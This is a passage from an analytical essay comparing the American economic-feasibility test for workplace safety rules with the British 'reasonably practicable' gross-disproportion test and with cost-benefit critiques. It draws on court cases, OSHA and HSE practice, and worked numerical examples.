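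RTI still expected the dust limit to strain some mills. Yarn makers had been earning an average return of 4.1% on their investment. If they could not raise prices, one of the six stages of yarn production would lose money, and returns on the others would range from 1.4% to 3.9%. Mills in two of the six stages would have trouble raising money for new equipment, and small companies would have the most trouble. However, RTI expected mills to raise prices and calculated that customers would buy only 1.68% less yarn as a result. Trade agreements helped keep that figure low, and so helped mills pass on their costs, by restricting textile imports from competitors that the dust limit did not cover.

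The two totals cover different requirements. The $2.7 billion included nearly $1.4 billion for winding, weaving and the stages between them, but OSHA later relaxed the limit for weaving to 750 micrograms, and RTI had estimated that mills could reach even 500 there at no cost. It also included $292 million for cotton gins, which came under a separate regulation. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that OSHA's estimate was a quarter of the true cost, but it does show that OSHA could have been badly wrong about the cost and still right that the industry would survive.

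RTI had allowed the mills at least eight years to comply, partly because suppliers might not be able to make the equipment faster. OSHA gave the mills four years. The Court answered that a mill unable to get equipment in time could presumably ask for a variance.

### How many firms can close

In the battery case, the consultants predicted that the lead standard might force as many as 200 small producers out of business. That cannot be a count of firms, because the D.C. Circuit put the whole industry at 138 firms with 200 plants. The court also said that at least 30 firms with 100 plants would remain, so the forecast implied the loss of up to 108 of the 138 firms, more than three-quarters.

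The standard was still feasible because the seven largest firms already made 90% of the batteries, and closures among the small ones would have raised that share only slightly. (When the court discussed the case in 1991, it attributed the 90% to the 30 surviving firms.) The judges also noted that small producers had never affected prices much. OSHA doubted the forecast anyway, because it thought the consultants had overestimated the costs and the industry was becoming more concentrated for other reasons.

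The court's reasoning has the awkward effect of making feasibility easier to show in an industry dominated by a few large companies, because such an industry has less competition to lose when small firms close. A rule that would be infeasible in an industry of 100 equal firms could be feasible in one where seven firms make nearly everything, even if it closed the same number of businesses in both.

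OSHA was more protective of small foundries casting brass, bronze and other metals that often contain lead. Foundries with fewer than 20 employees made up 60% of this industry. In 1989 OSHA concluded that large foundries could afford a lead limit of 50 micrograms but that between 42% and 57% of small ones would close. It therefore found the limit economically infeasible for the industry as a whole.

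After further study, OSHA set a limit of 75 micrograms for small foundries and kept 50 for large ones. Inspection records showed that most readings at small foundries were either below 100 or above 200. Some foundries had largely controlled their lead, and others had done very little. Those that had done little needed much the same equipment to meet a limit of 75 as to meet one of 100 or 150, so a looser limit would have saved them little.

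OSHA counted 736 small foundries and expected 259 to have to pay for new controls and about 138 to close. It found that competition would survive because the foundries expected to close had only about 4% of the industry's capacity, or 6% to 7% on more pessimistic assumptions. The D.C. Circuit agreed and called the effect on the industry "rather modest". The expense fell mainly on foundries that lacked good control even at the 200-microgram limit in place since 1971, so many of the 138 probably fitted Judge McGowan's description of an employer that had lagged behind its industry.

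It is hard to see why the limit of 50 was infeasible if the limit of 75 was not. If 42% to 57% of the 736 small foundries had closed, the industry would have lost about 310 to 420 of them. If these were about as large as the 138, they would have had 9% to 12% of the industry's capacity. This rough calculation suggests that the closures would have removed about as much of the foundry industry as the court had been willing to let the battery industry lose. In 1989 OSHA gave most weight to the share of small firms that would close, and in 1990 to the share of capacity that would be lost. The court did not have to choose between these measures, because the foundries were challenging the limits OSHA had imposed, not the stricter one it had given up.

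A rule can also be feasible for an industry close to collapse, unless the rule is likely to make the difference between survival and failure. In 1978 about 250 independent companies broke up old batteries to recover the lead. A decade later only two or three were left. They could not raise their prices, and OSHA estimated that compliance would cost one of them 2% to 16% of its profits and another 2% to 22%. Their trade association argued that any further expense would put them out of business. OSHA attributed the decline to hazardous-waste law and to the price of scrap lead, which had fallen from 27 cents a pound in 1980 to 6 cents in 1985. The court accepted this explanation. It said that a small extra cost could in principle be enough to destroy an industry, but the association had not shown that this one would.

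### The ingot makers and the borrowed profits

Ingot makers melt scrap metal into blocks of brass and bronze, which they sell to foundries. There were only 16 ingot makers. OSHA estimated that the lead standard would cost each plant $181,000 a year, or $2.9 million for the industry. The ingot makers could not easily raise prices, because some customers could process scrap themselves, so most or all of the cost would have to come out of profits.

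OSHA therefore needed to know what the ingot makers earned. The industry submitted figures from the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney for 11 of the 16 producers. Together, these 11 had lost money in each year from 1983 to 1985 and had made almost nothing in 1986. OSHA gave these figures little weight, because a single total could hide a few very weak firms among healthier ones. It instead used the average profit in the ingot makers' SIC code, which it got from Dun & Bradstreet, a company that collects business data. That average was 1.7% of sales, and OSHA used it to calculate that the ingot makers had earned about $5.7 million in 1987.

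The $2.9 million expense is about half of $5.7 million, but firms can deduct it from their taxable income, so OSHA put the real loss at about 34% of profits. It judged that the industry would survive because demand for the remaining firms' ingots would probably increase as other firms left.

But the average came from 60 firms, and even if all 16 ingot makers were among them, most of the firms were in other lines of business. The court did not see how OSHA could reject the industry's figures for covering only 11 ingot makers and then rely on figures that mostly described other companies. The Dun & Bradstreet data also could not show how profits varied among ingot makers, which was the fault OSHA had found in the industry's data. Nearly all the other evidence suggested that the industry could not bear the cost. At least 30 producers had left the business since the 1950s, and OSHA's own consultant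 had concluded that the firms could not sustain the loss of profit in the long run. OSHA had also obtained the 1987 data after the public comment period had closed. The court vacated the finding and told OSHA to reconsider. Meanwhile, the ingot makers still had to give workers the same level of protection, but they could use respirators to do it.

The court did not decide the case by the size of the loss. In the same decision, it upheld the standard for the five remaining copper recyclers, although compliance would take about 25% of their profits after tax relief, far above OSHA's later screening level of 10%.

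The case also shows why a check on revenue alone would be unreliable. OSHA's figures imply that the ingot makers sold about $335 million of metal a year. The $2.9 million cost was less than 1% of that, so the standard would have passed the revenue check even though it could have taken a third of the ingot makers' small profit.

### Where an industry begins and ends

OSHA erred on the ingot makers by measuring profits across a wider group of companies than the one it was regulating. The choice of group affects every later step. Suppose a sector contains two industries. One earns $900 million a year in profits and would pay $10 million a year to comply with a rule, while the other earns $20 million and would pay $15 million. The rule would take less than 3% of the sector's profits but 75% of the second industry's. A regulator can therefore make almost any rule look affordable by defining the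 industry broadly enough. If it defines the industry too narrowly, however, each struggling group of firms becomes an industry of its own, and the test begins to resemble the firm-by-firm judgment that the courts rejected.

The steelmakers disputed whether leaded steel should count as its own industry. A few companies added lead to some of their steel and were losing money on it in 1987, and one had lost $13 million. If leaded steel was a separate industry, it had no profits to pay for controls. OSHA instead compared the cost, at most about $737,000 a year for a plant, with the finances of the whole steel industry, which expected to earn about $900 million. The court allowed this because the same plants made both leaded and unleaded steel, cast leaded steel no more than twice a day, and kept investing in it despite the losses.

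Elsewhere in the decision, the court said that a conglomerate's ownership of a copper smelter should not affect whether a rule was feasible, because the conglomerate's managers would close a plant that earned too little, just as an independent owner would. The two passages, written by different judges, are consistent if a parent company's profits count only when the regulated work is an integral part of the business that earns them. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count a parent company's profits for frontier AI developers, some of which are divisions of much larger companies.

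OSHA can change how it defines an industry. It first treated foundries and ingot makers as one industry, then separated them with the court's permission, which made the ingot makers' losses much harder to overlook. It also set the two limits by foundry size, but it did not treat small foundries as a separate industry when it predicted closures. The 138 foundries it expected to close were about 19% of small foundries, but OSHA and the court compared them with the whole industry's capacity, of which they made up only 4%.

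OSHA used 14 inspection files to study foundries below the dividing line of 20 employees, but eight of the files came from foundries with between 20 and 30 workers, which had to meet the stricter limit. The court accepted those files as the next-best evidence because these foundries used equipment similar to that of the smaller ones.

The divided limit also restored a little of the competitive pressure that a common rule is supposed to remove. A foundry with 22 workers had to meet a limit of 50 micrograms, while one with 18 workers that might bid for the same orders had to meet only 75. The larger foundry could make the kind of complaint that Judge McGowan had recognized in the asbestos case, but OSHA accepted the unfairness to keep more small foundries open. The copper recyclers asked for a similar exception, but OSHA refused because all five employed more than 150 people.

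OSHA's most ambitious attempt to avoid such detailed work failed. In 1989 it issued a single rule with limits for 428 substances. It had estimated the rule's costs across broad sectors, such as chemicals and allied products, which includes makers of drugs, paint, soap and fertilizer. In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, struck down all 428 limits because OSHA had not adequately shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels or that each affected industry could meet the new limit. On cost, the judges objected that a sector-wide average could hide an industry that the rule would ruin. OSHA could use broad sectors only if it showed that no industry within them would suffer disproportionately.

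This protects small industries from the kind of averaging that OSHA had used for the ingot makers, but it makes each rule much more work to produce. If each of the 428 substances had affected only five industries, OSHA would have needed more than 2,000 separate findings. After the decision, the earlier limits, most of them from 1971, came back into force.

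## The UK case for judging each safeguard on its own

British law needs far fewer findings about whole industries than OSHA does, because each employer has to weigh its own safeguards. The main argument for this approach is that workplaces differ. Suppose two factories both keep their dust just below a legal limit. One could halve its dust by spending £5,000 on better hoods, while the other would have to spend £2 million. An American exposure limit requires nothing more of either factory. OSHA could halve the limit if the industry as a whole could bear the cost, but then both factories would have to pay. The British test can require the first factory to buy the hoods without requiring the second to spend £2 million.

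### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

The test comes from a lawsuit over the death of a miner named Edwards, who was killed in 1947 when the side of an underground road collapsed in a Welsh colliery. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's newly nationalized mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach had not been reasonably practicable.

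In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what that proof involved. The owner had to weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". If the two were in gross disproportion, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the owner did not have to act. Asquith added that the owner must weigh them before an accident happens.

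The Coal Board lost because it had not weighed the danger against the cost of preventing it. It objected to the expense of shoring up all its roads, but only some of them needed support, and the Board had not worked out which ones or what the work would cost. Its argument resembled an industry's complaint about the total cost of a new standard. The court wanted to know how dangerous particular roads were, and a large national cost did not show that.

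Mine owners could also win under the test. In *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd* (1954), part of a mine roof fell on a worker because of slickenside, a smooth, hidden break in the rock. The company had tested the roof by tapping it but had not put in props. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided for the company because the danger was very rare and props would have been a considerable expense without giving anything like complete protection. Lord Reid still warned that judges should be slow to call a practicable precaution unreasonable when lives are at stake.

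Asquith required a gross disproportion, but Lord Oaksey, in the mine roof case, asked only whether the time, trouble and expense were disproportionate to the risk. Lawyers still argue about this difference.

### Who has to prove it

Both cases were claims for compensation. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the same burden on employers in criminal trials, where the prosecution normally has to prove everything, though employers need to prove their case only on the balance of probabilities. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that section 40 was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers choose to run businesses that carry these duties and usually know better than the prosecution what they could have done.

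The burden of proof matters a lot when a firm says it cannot afford a safeguard. In the American cotton dust case, OSHA had to work without the industry's confidential cost data. A British employer that says a guard would have cost too much has to show what the guard would have cost and how little it would have achieved, so withholding its figures weakens its own defense.

### How large the disproportion must be

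HSE later turned Asquith's scales into arithmetic. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from the files of a pipeline operators' association, contains a formula that amounts to this:

**C > DF × B**

Here C is the cost of a measure, B is the monetary value of the harm it would prevent, and DF is the disproportion factor. The employer may leave the measure out only if C is greater than DF times B.

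Suppose 50 workers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a machine accident every year, and a guard that lasts 20 years would remove nine-tenths of that risk. On average, the guard would prevent 0.09 deaths over its life. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) used a benchmark value of about £1 million for preventing a death, so the guard's benefit would be £90,000, leaving aside injuries and the timing of payments. An ordinary cost-benefit comparison would reject a guard that cost £200,000. If the benefit were multiplied by a factor of 3, the employer would have to buy the guard at any price up to £270,000, including £200,000.

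The £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life has that price. HSE doubled the figure for deaths from cancer, because it thought people would pay more to avoid them.

HSE has never fixed the factor. Its guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives rules of thumb that date from its evidence to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under these rules, the factor is up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE's specialists on hazardous installations use similar figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) says that in the nuclear industry the factor in practice falls from 10 at the regulator's basic safety level to 1 where the risk is so low that inspectors would not normally press for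 further improvements.

One good reason for a factor above 1 is that employers do the calculation, and most of their likely mistakes favor them. Suppose a safeguard costs 100 and would prevent harm worth 100. An employer that overestimates the cost by half and counts only half the benefit will compare 150 with 50. It could then refuse the safeguard under a factor of 1, but would still have to buy it under a factor of 3, because 150 is exactly three times 50. The factor also allows for the employer saving the money while somebody else bears the risk.

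HSE also favors safety in how it discounts the future. It discounts costs at 3.5% a year but health benefits at an effective 1.5%, because it assumes that people value safety more as they grow richer. A £1 million cost due in 20 years therefore counts as about £503,000 today, while a health benefit of the same size counts as about £742,000. This difference most strengthens the case for safeguards against diseases that develop slowly, such as those caused by dust.

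HSE expects employers to make a simple comparison in many cases and a detailed one only for major hazards. It tells its inspectors that an employer cannot rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone and should test whether the answer changes under different assumptions. HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on which factors make a cost grossly disproportionate. The formula is therefore HSE's way of applying the law, and a judge could reason differently.

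### Which costs go on the scale

*Reducing risks, protecting people* also sets out the costs that HSE counts when it considers a new regulation. These are the costs that duty holders cannot avoid if they adopt the measure, including installation, operation, maintenance and any productivity lost as a direct result. If a standard guard would work as well as a deluxe one, HSE counts only the price of the standard guard. It subtracts savings that the measure will produce, such as less damage to equipment and fewer interruptions from accidents.

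These principles make just as much sense for a single employer, and they allow delay to count as part of the sacrifice. If a firm must stop a production line for a week to fit a guard, the lost week counts. But the firm cannot claim the week if it could have fitted the guard during its usual summer shutdown. It also should not claim the full value of goods that it only sells a week late.

HSE does not consider whether a duty holder can afford a measure, because it wants duty holders to have "a level playing field". A rich firm and a poor one with the same machine and the same risk must provide the same safeguard. Under HSE's principles, the US government would not have needed the accounts of the Smith Steel foundry in Texas, which it spent years obtaining.

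HSE's list does not mention sales lost to a rival, which in some cases could decide whether a firm must buy a safeguard. In the earlier two-firm example, the safeguard costs 2, and a firm that buys it alone loses another 3 in sales. Suppose the safeguard would prevent harm worth 1.5 and the factor is 3. The firm must then accept a sacrifice of up to 4.5, so it has to buy the safeguard if only the 2 counts but is excused if the lost sales bring the total to 5.

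HSE's principles suggest leaving the 3 out. HSE generally measures cost by the economic resources that a measure uses up, and a sale that moves from one firm to another uses up none. It also refuses to subtract profits that a firm might make by selling extra output, or gains from a better reputation. It would be odd to count what a firm loses in the market because of a safeguard but ignore what it gains there. Still, the wording "money, time or trouble" is loose enough for a defendant to argue that the 3 should count.

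### When rivals' conduct counts

Under the British test, the practices of a firm's rivals matter mainly as evidence of what is practicable. Inspectors look for good practice, which comes from discussions where HSE and the people concerned with a hazard try to agree on what is reasonably practicable. If other workshops have fitted extractor fans and stayed in business, a workshop without them will struggle to argue that fans are unreasonable.

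HSE assumes that someone already weighed cost against risk when a good practice was formally adopted. An employer therefore cannot use its own cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less than good practice requires. Some good practice, such as an Approved Code of Practice, also has legal force. If a prosecutor proves that an employer did not follow a relevant code, the court will find the employer at fault on that point unless the employer complied with the law in some other way.

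This gives British law some of the effect of a common American standard. Once HSE has recognized a practice, each firm can expect inspectors to demand much the same of its competitors. The loss of 3 from paying alone should then shrink, but only as far as HSE enforces the practice. A firm that installs the fans five years before an inspector visits its rival still loses sales during those years.

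In 2026, for example, HSE published guidance for workshops that cut engineered stone, a kitchen worktop material that can give off large amounts of silica dust. Dry cutting can expose workers to 5 to 10 times as much dust as wet cutting. HSE announced more than 1,000 inspections over the following 12 months and said that equally good low-silica materials were available. Workshops that cut dry, including those that did so because their rivals did, now have a much weaker excuse.

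### Noise in the knitting factories

Following accepted practice can also protect an employer that turns out to have harmed people. *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Ltd* (2011) concerned workers who said that noise in knitting factories in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire had damaged their hearing. Their daily exposure had averaged between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice had treated 90 as the limit, although some people lose hearing at lower levels. Sound at 90 decibels carries about three times as much energy as sound at 85. Regulations required employers to act at 85 from January 1990.

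The workers sued for negligence and under a section of the Factories Act 1961 that required employers to make workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The trial judge held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when it became clear that stricter European rules would become law. He allowed such employers some time to respond and made them liable only from 1990. The Court of Appeal thought they should have acted by the late 1970s. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by three votes to two and restored the trial judge's view of the ordinary employer. The majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the time. The dissenting judges thought that a workplace that damaged people's hearing was not safe, whatever employers believed.

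The trial judge treated two larger companies more strictly because they had better safety advice and understood by about 1983 that noise below 90 decibels was dangerous. He gave them two years to act and set their date at 1985. He applied a rule from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968). Under that rule, an employer may follow a general practice but must keep reasonably up to date, and may have to do more than the average employer if it knows more.

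The result is fair to workers, since a company that knows it is hurting people has little excuse for waiting. But it puts the better-informed company at a disadvantage. For five years it had to take a precaution that its smaller competitors did not, and it might have avoided this by employing fewer experts. The duty to keep up to date limits how much a firm can gain from ignorance, but in this industry it still left ordinary employers several more years to act.

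### If the laggards set the practice

If employers can defend themselves by pointing to common practice, a whole trade can keep its standards low. Each firm does what the others do, nobody pays for better safeguards, and a court then finds that nobody acted unreasonably. This differs from the problem that worried the American judges in the asbestos case, which was a firm that had fallen behind the rest of its industry.

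In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), Mr Justice Mustill found that British shipyards had known for many years that noise deafened their workers and had treated the deafness as an unavoidable part of the job. He held them liable only from 1963, when the government published a pamphlet about the problem. Workers got nothing for the hearing they had lost before then.

The law distinguishes good practice from common practice. The rule in *Stokes* does not protect an employer that follows a common practice if it is "clearly bad" in the light of common sense or newer knowledge. HSE does not accept a practice just because most firms follow it. Where existing practice is inadequate or out of date, HSE expects a fresh assessment of the risk, and it can issue guidance, as it did for engineered stone.

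In the nuclear industry, standards have moved the other way. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained that the newest plant tends to become the benchmark for the next, so requirements keep rising with no clear link to higher risk. The nuclear regulator lowered some of its radiation targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, not because it had found radiation to be more dangerous. Inspectors also questioned a Japanese reactor design because a crane could lift fuel higher than the 30-centimeter limit at Sizewell B. One suggested alternative required a 230-meter ramp. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after much expense and delay.

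The difference is probably who sets the benchmark. Nuclear operators need a license, and specialist inspectors examine their plans before they build. Nobody examined shipyard noise that way in the 1950s. The reply to the objection is therefore convincing where a capable regulator reviews the trade's practice, but weak where nobody reviews it until a worker sues.

### When HSE considers a whole industry

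HSE also helps make rules for whole industries, so the British system is closer to the American one than a comparison of OSHA with a British inspector would suggest. Like OSHA, HSE consults businesses, trade associations and unions on proposed regulations, and it estimates the costs and benefits for everyone affected. Some regulations allow each employer a defense based on cost, but others are absolute. A firm under an absolute regulation is in much the same position as an American firm under an exposure limit, because officials and ministers considered the cost before making the rule.

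HSE compares those costs with the harm prevented, deliberately favoring safety, whereas OSHA asks whether the industry will survive them. HSE excludes ability to pay at this stage too. In the case of the American ingot makers, officials following HSE's principles would have asked how much illness the $2.9 million a year would prevent. If the answer was a lot, they should not have counted the industry's low profits in the calculation.

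In principle, then, a British regulation could close an industry that an American court would protect. This is unlikely to happen by accident, because HSE can weigh wider political and fairness considerations alongside cost-benefit analysis, and ministers, who have the final say on regulations, would hear from the industry. But an industry could not enforce this political protection the way the ingot makers enforced economic feasibility.

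### Objections from Brussels

A 1989 European Union directive required employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect related to work, with an exception for unusual events beyond their control. The European Commission argued that Britain, then a member state, gave employers a much wider excuse by requiring them to protect workers only "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Commission v United Kingdom* (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not make employers liable without fault for every accident, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording broke the directive. The ruling therefore does not establish that the British test protects workers as well as a stricter duty would.

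The Commission took a similar position on medical devices in 2010, when it objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost in deciding how far to reduce a risk. The standards body then confirmed that in Europe manufacturers had to reduce risks "as far as possible", without taking economic considerations into account. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) reports that the bodies that certified devices no longer knew when manufacturers could stop reducing risks, and that some consultants advised their clients to put any cost analysis in a separate document.

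Fraser and Bello y Villarino favor a test of reasonableness for AI because it makes firms justify their judgments about cost openly. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the British test, with help from HSE staff, to machine-learning models that inspect welds. The medical device example supports Fraser and Bello y Villarino's argument, but it concerns a duty that ignores cost altogether, whereas OSHA considers cost and has to publish its estimates.

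### How firm the threshold is

The word "gross" matters a great deal in the British test, but its legal basis is less secure than HSE's guidance suggests. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, recalls that in the knitting case Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute. Lord Mance said the Act requires the employer only to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce found disagreement over whether this remark binds other courts. HSE still uses the stricter test. In 2025 it was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

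The Taskforce wanted ministers to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate, which would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people at risk and the cost, among other things. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government made a narrower promise to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for nuclear employers while maintaining the protection of workers and the public. It intended to finish by the end of 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported that an assessment at the end of September found significant progress on only 10 of the Taskforce's 47 recommendations.

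*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), a commentary from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, warns that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the baseline regulators use to judge what is proportionate. In the machine guard example, the employer has to pay £200,000 to prevent harm valued at £90,000. If "proportionate" came to mean that cost should not exceed benefit, the employer could leave the guard out.

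## The case for weighing costs against benefits instead

A third group of lawyers and economists think a regulator should adopt a rule when its benefits exceed its costs, so they would be content to leave out a £200,000 guard that prevents £90,000 of harm. They think both the American and the British tests apply a different standard. The American test is whether an industry can survive an expense, and it may be able to survive one that does very little good. Under the British test, with a disproportion factor of 3, an employer may have to spend almost £3 to prevent £1 of harm.

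The phrase "benefits exceed costs" covers several rules, as Driesen points out in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* (2011). Under the strictest, the regulator keeps tightening a limit until the last dollar of cost prevents exactly a dollar of harm. Under a looser one, the regulator may choose any limit whose total benefits exceed its total costs. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, has favored a still looser version in which costs should not grossly exceed benefits, which is close to the British test.

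Like HSE's principles, cost-benefit analysis leaves out sales that only move between rivals. In the two-firm example, a rule binding both firms costs 4, so the regulator should adopt it if the two safeguards together prevent harm worth more than 4, regardless of what either firm earns.

### Benzene and significant risk

The Supreme Court first faced this argument in a 1980 case about benzene, a liquid found in motor fuel, solvents and many other products. Two years earlier, OSHA had cut the permissible exposure limit from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Studies had linked benzene to leukemia at high concentrations, but the Court called the evidence of harm at 10 parts per million "sketchy at best". OSHA had relied on its general policy for substances that cause cancer, which was to presume that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and then set the limit as low as the industry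 could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

The benzene rule would have cost about $266 million for equipment, up to $205 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year after that. It would have reduced benzene exposure for only 35,000 workers. The initial expense was about $1,390 for each worker who benefited in rubber manufacturing, and $82,000 for each of 300 workers in the part of oil refining that made benzene. The industry-wide test gives refiners no grounds to object to this difference if they can afford $82,000 a worker. An economist would ask whether the same money could protect more people elsewhere.

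The Fifth Circuit had struck the limit down because OSHA had not shown a reasonable relationship between costs and benefits. The Supreme Court affirmed without deciding whether the Fifth Circuit was right about costs. Justice Stevens, writing for a plurality (the largest group of justices on the winning side, but not a majority), relied on section 3(8) of the OSH Act, which defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment. He concluded that OSHA must find that a substance poses a significant health risk at existing exposures, and that a lower limit is therefore needed, before it considers what is feasible. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor might well be.

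OSHA must show that a hazard poses a significant risk before it can impose even a cheap limit. Once it has shown this, it may require expensive controls up to the point of infeasibility. OSHA later gathered more evidence on benzene and in 1987 adopted the same limit of 1 part per million.

The requirement has also kept OSHA from acting on hazards that worried the experts. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, all the medical experts agreed that the dust in cottonseed oil mills was more than a nuisance and recommended monitoring the workers' health. OSHA still found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits could substantially reduce.

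Justice Powell joined most of the plurality opinion in the benzene case, but he would also have required OSHA to determine that a standard's economic effects "bear a reasonable relationship to the expected benefits", as the Supreme Court recalled in the cotton dust case. No other justice in the benzene case expressly decided the cost question that way. The textile manufacturers, represented by Robert Bork, argued for much the same requirement the following year and lost.

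Powell took no part in the cotton dust decision, and none of the three dissenters adopted his view. Justice Stewart thought OSHA had failed to justify its cost estimate, while Justice Rehnquist and Chief Justice Burger thought the provision was unconstitutional. The cost-benefit reading of section 6(b)(5) has therefore never come close to winning a majority in the Supreme Court. Its strongest support has come from scholars who think Congress chose the wrong test.

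### Rich industries and poor ones

Masur and Posner (2010), in *Against Feasibility Analysis*, argue that the feasibility test has no moral justification and that it leads to both too much regulation and too little, because it measures a rule's cost against the industry's finances instead of against the harm. An example with two invented industries shows how each error can happen. It values a prevented death at $6.8 million, the figure OSHA used for its 2006 rule on hexavalent chromium, a cancer-causing form of the metal used in plating and pigments.

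| | Rich industry | Poor industry |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Annual profit | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Annual cost of the rule | $80 million | $5 million |
| Deaths prevented each year | 2 | 4 |
| Value of preventing them | $13.6 million | $27.2 million |

In the rich industry, the rule passes both of OSHA's screening checks. If the risk is significant and no weaker limit would protect workers as well, OSHA should impose the rule, even though its cost is nearly six times its benefit. In the poor industry, the rule would cost five times the annual profit. If customers will not pay much more, the industry would collapse, so OSHA must choose a weaker limit and some workers will go on dying. Yet the rule would prevent harm worth more than five times its cost. Even if the industry closed, that would be a mistake only if owners, workers and customers together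 lost more than $27.2 million a year.

Masur and Posner also criticize feasibility analysis for focusing on plant closures. Closures are an unreliable measure of job losses, because an employer can close a plant and transfer the workers, or keep it open and dismiss half of them. Economists have traditionally treated lost jobs as a temporary cost, since most people find other work. Masur and Posner say that if the hardship matters, the regulator can estimate it and add it to the other costs. They see no reason to count closures while ignoring what consumers lose when prices rise or products disappear.

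They also found that the test is little help once some closures are likely. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated pollution from 158 pulp and paper mills, it compared options that would close two, four or nine of them, and chose the one that would close two. Nine closures would have been fewer than 6% of the mills, and it is hard to tell from the word "feasible" alone whether that is too many.

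The order in which rules are adopted can matter too, because each rule uses up some of what an industry can afford. Suppose an industry can bear $10 million a year. One rule costs $8 million and saves one life, and another costs $6 million and saves ten. If the regulator starts with the $8 million rule, it cannot later impose the other. Masur and Posner call this path dependence. A regulator comparing costs with benefits would have a reason to choose the $6 million rule, whichever was proposed first.

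### Who bears the harm

Driesen is the best-known defender of the feasibility test, whose main reply in *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation* is that the total cost of a rule doesn't show who pays it. Suppose a rule costs $10 million and saves one worker from a painful death by cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, it can recover the money by charging $10 more for each. If a rule with the same cost and benefit would shut down much of an industry and put 10,000 people out of work, the decision is much harder, but a simple comparison of costs and benefits treats the two rules alike.

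Driesen argues that cancer and unemployment both concentrate a large loss on a few people, whereas a small price increase hardly affects anyone. He therefore thinks a regulator should reduce serious hazards as far as it can without causing widespread closures. Closures are an imperfect measure of lost jobs, but they are easier to predict than other dismissals. They accounted for 43% to 49% of displaced long-term employees in three surveys covering 2001 to 2007. Driesen also cites research finding that people who lose a job remain less happy even after they find another.

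This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has said why closures matter, but a less convincing reason to ignore small costs altogether. Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, objects that a $1 loss to each of 100,000 people still counts if the aim is to increase total well-being. Small costs can also add up. A household that pays an extra $10 on each of 100 products because of 100 different rules is $1,000 worse off. Driesen would have Congress review the combined cost of whole regulatory programs, but that does not help an agency decide on the hundredth rule.

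Waisman prefers to defend feasibility on grounds of equity, comparing a rule's benefit to each worker with its cost to each person who pays for it. The chromium rule is again the example. Lowering the limit from 10 micrograms per cubic meter to 5 reduced a worker's annual risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At $6.8 million for each death prevented, that reduction is worth about $4,370 to the worker. The extra cost was $112 million, which Waisman expected millions of consumers to share at less than $100 each. Waisman therefore thinks the stricter limit was right, even though the limit of 10 would have had the larger net benefit under one plausible set of assumptions.

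The equity argument explains fairly well why a society might spend more than $6.8 million to prevent a death. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) also disputes that feasibility is indefensible, and Waisman credits Keating's earlier work with grounding feasibility in fairness between those who create risks and those who suffer them. But equity is a weaker reason for stopping at the point where an industry would fail. Waisman's defense of that upper limit applies only if the industry is still worth having, all things considered. The poor industry above may not meet that condition, since four people die each year to keep a $1 million profit.

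### Putting a price on the harm

Driesen's other main reply is that cost-benefit analysis looks precise only until someone tries to do it. For the chromium rule, Driesen took these annual figures from Masur and Posner's own account:

| Limit (micrograms per cubic meter) | Benefits ($ million) | Costs ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60–1,587 | 1,762–1,815 |
| 0.5 | 57–1,496 | 996–1,033 |
| 1 | 53–1,382 | 552–570 |
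| 5 | 36–896 | 273–282 |
| 10 | 25–584 | 165–170 |
| 20 | 13–288 | 109–112 |

For five of the six limits, the cost falls within the range of possible benefits. The best limit is 1 if every benefit is at the top of its range, and no limit is worth its cost if every benefit is at the bottom. At the midpoints, the best limit is 5, the one OSHA chose, but nobody has shown that the true benefits are near the midpoints. Masur and Posner concluded only that the best limit was probably between 1 and 10. These figures also leave out illnesses other than cancer that OSHA could not quantify.

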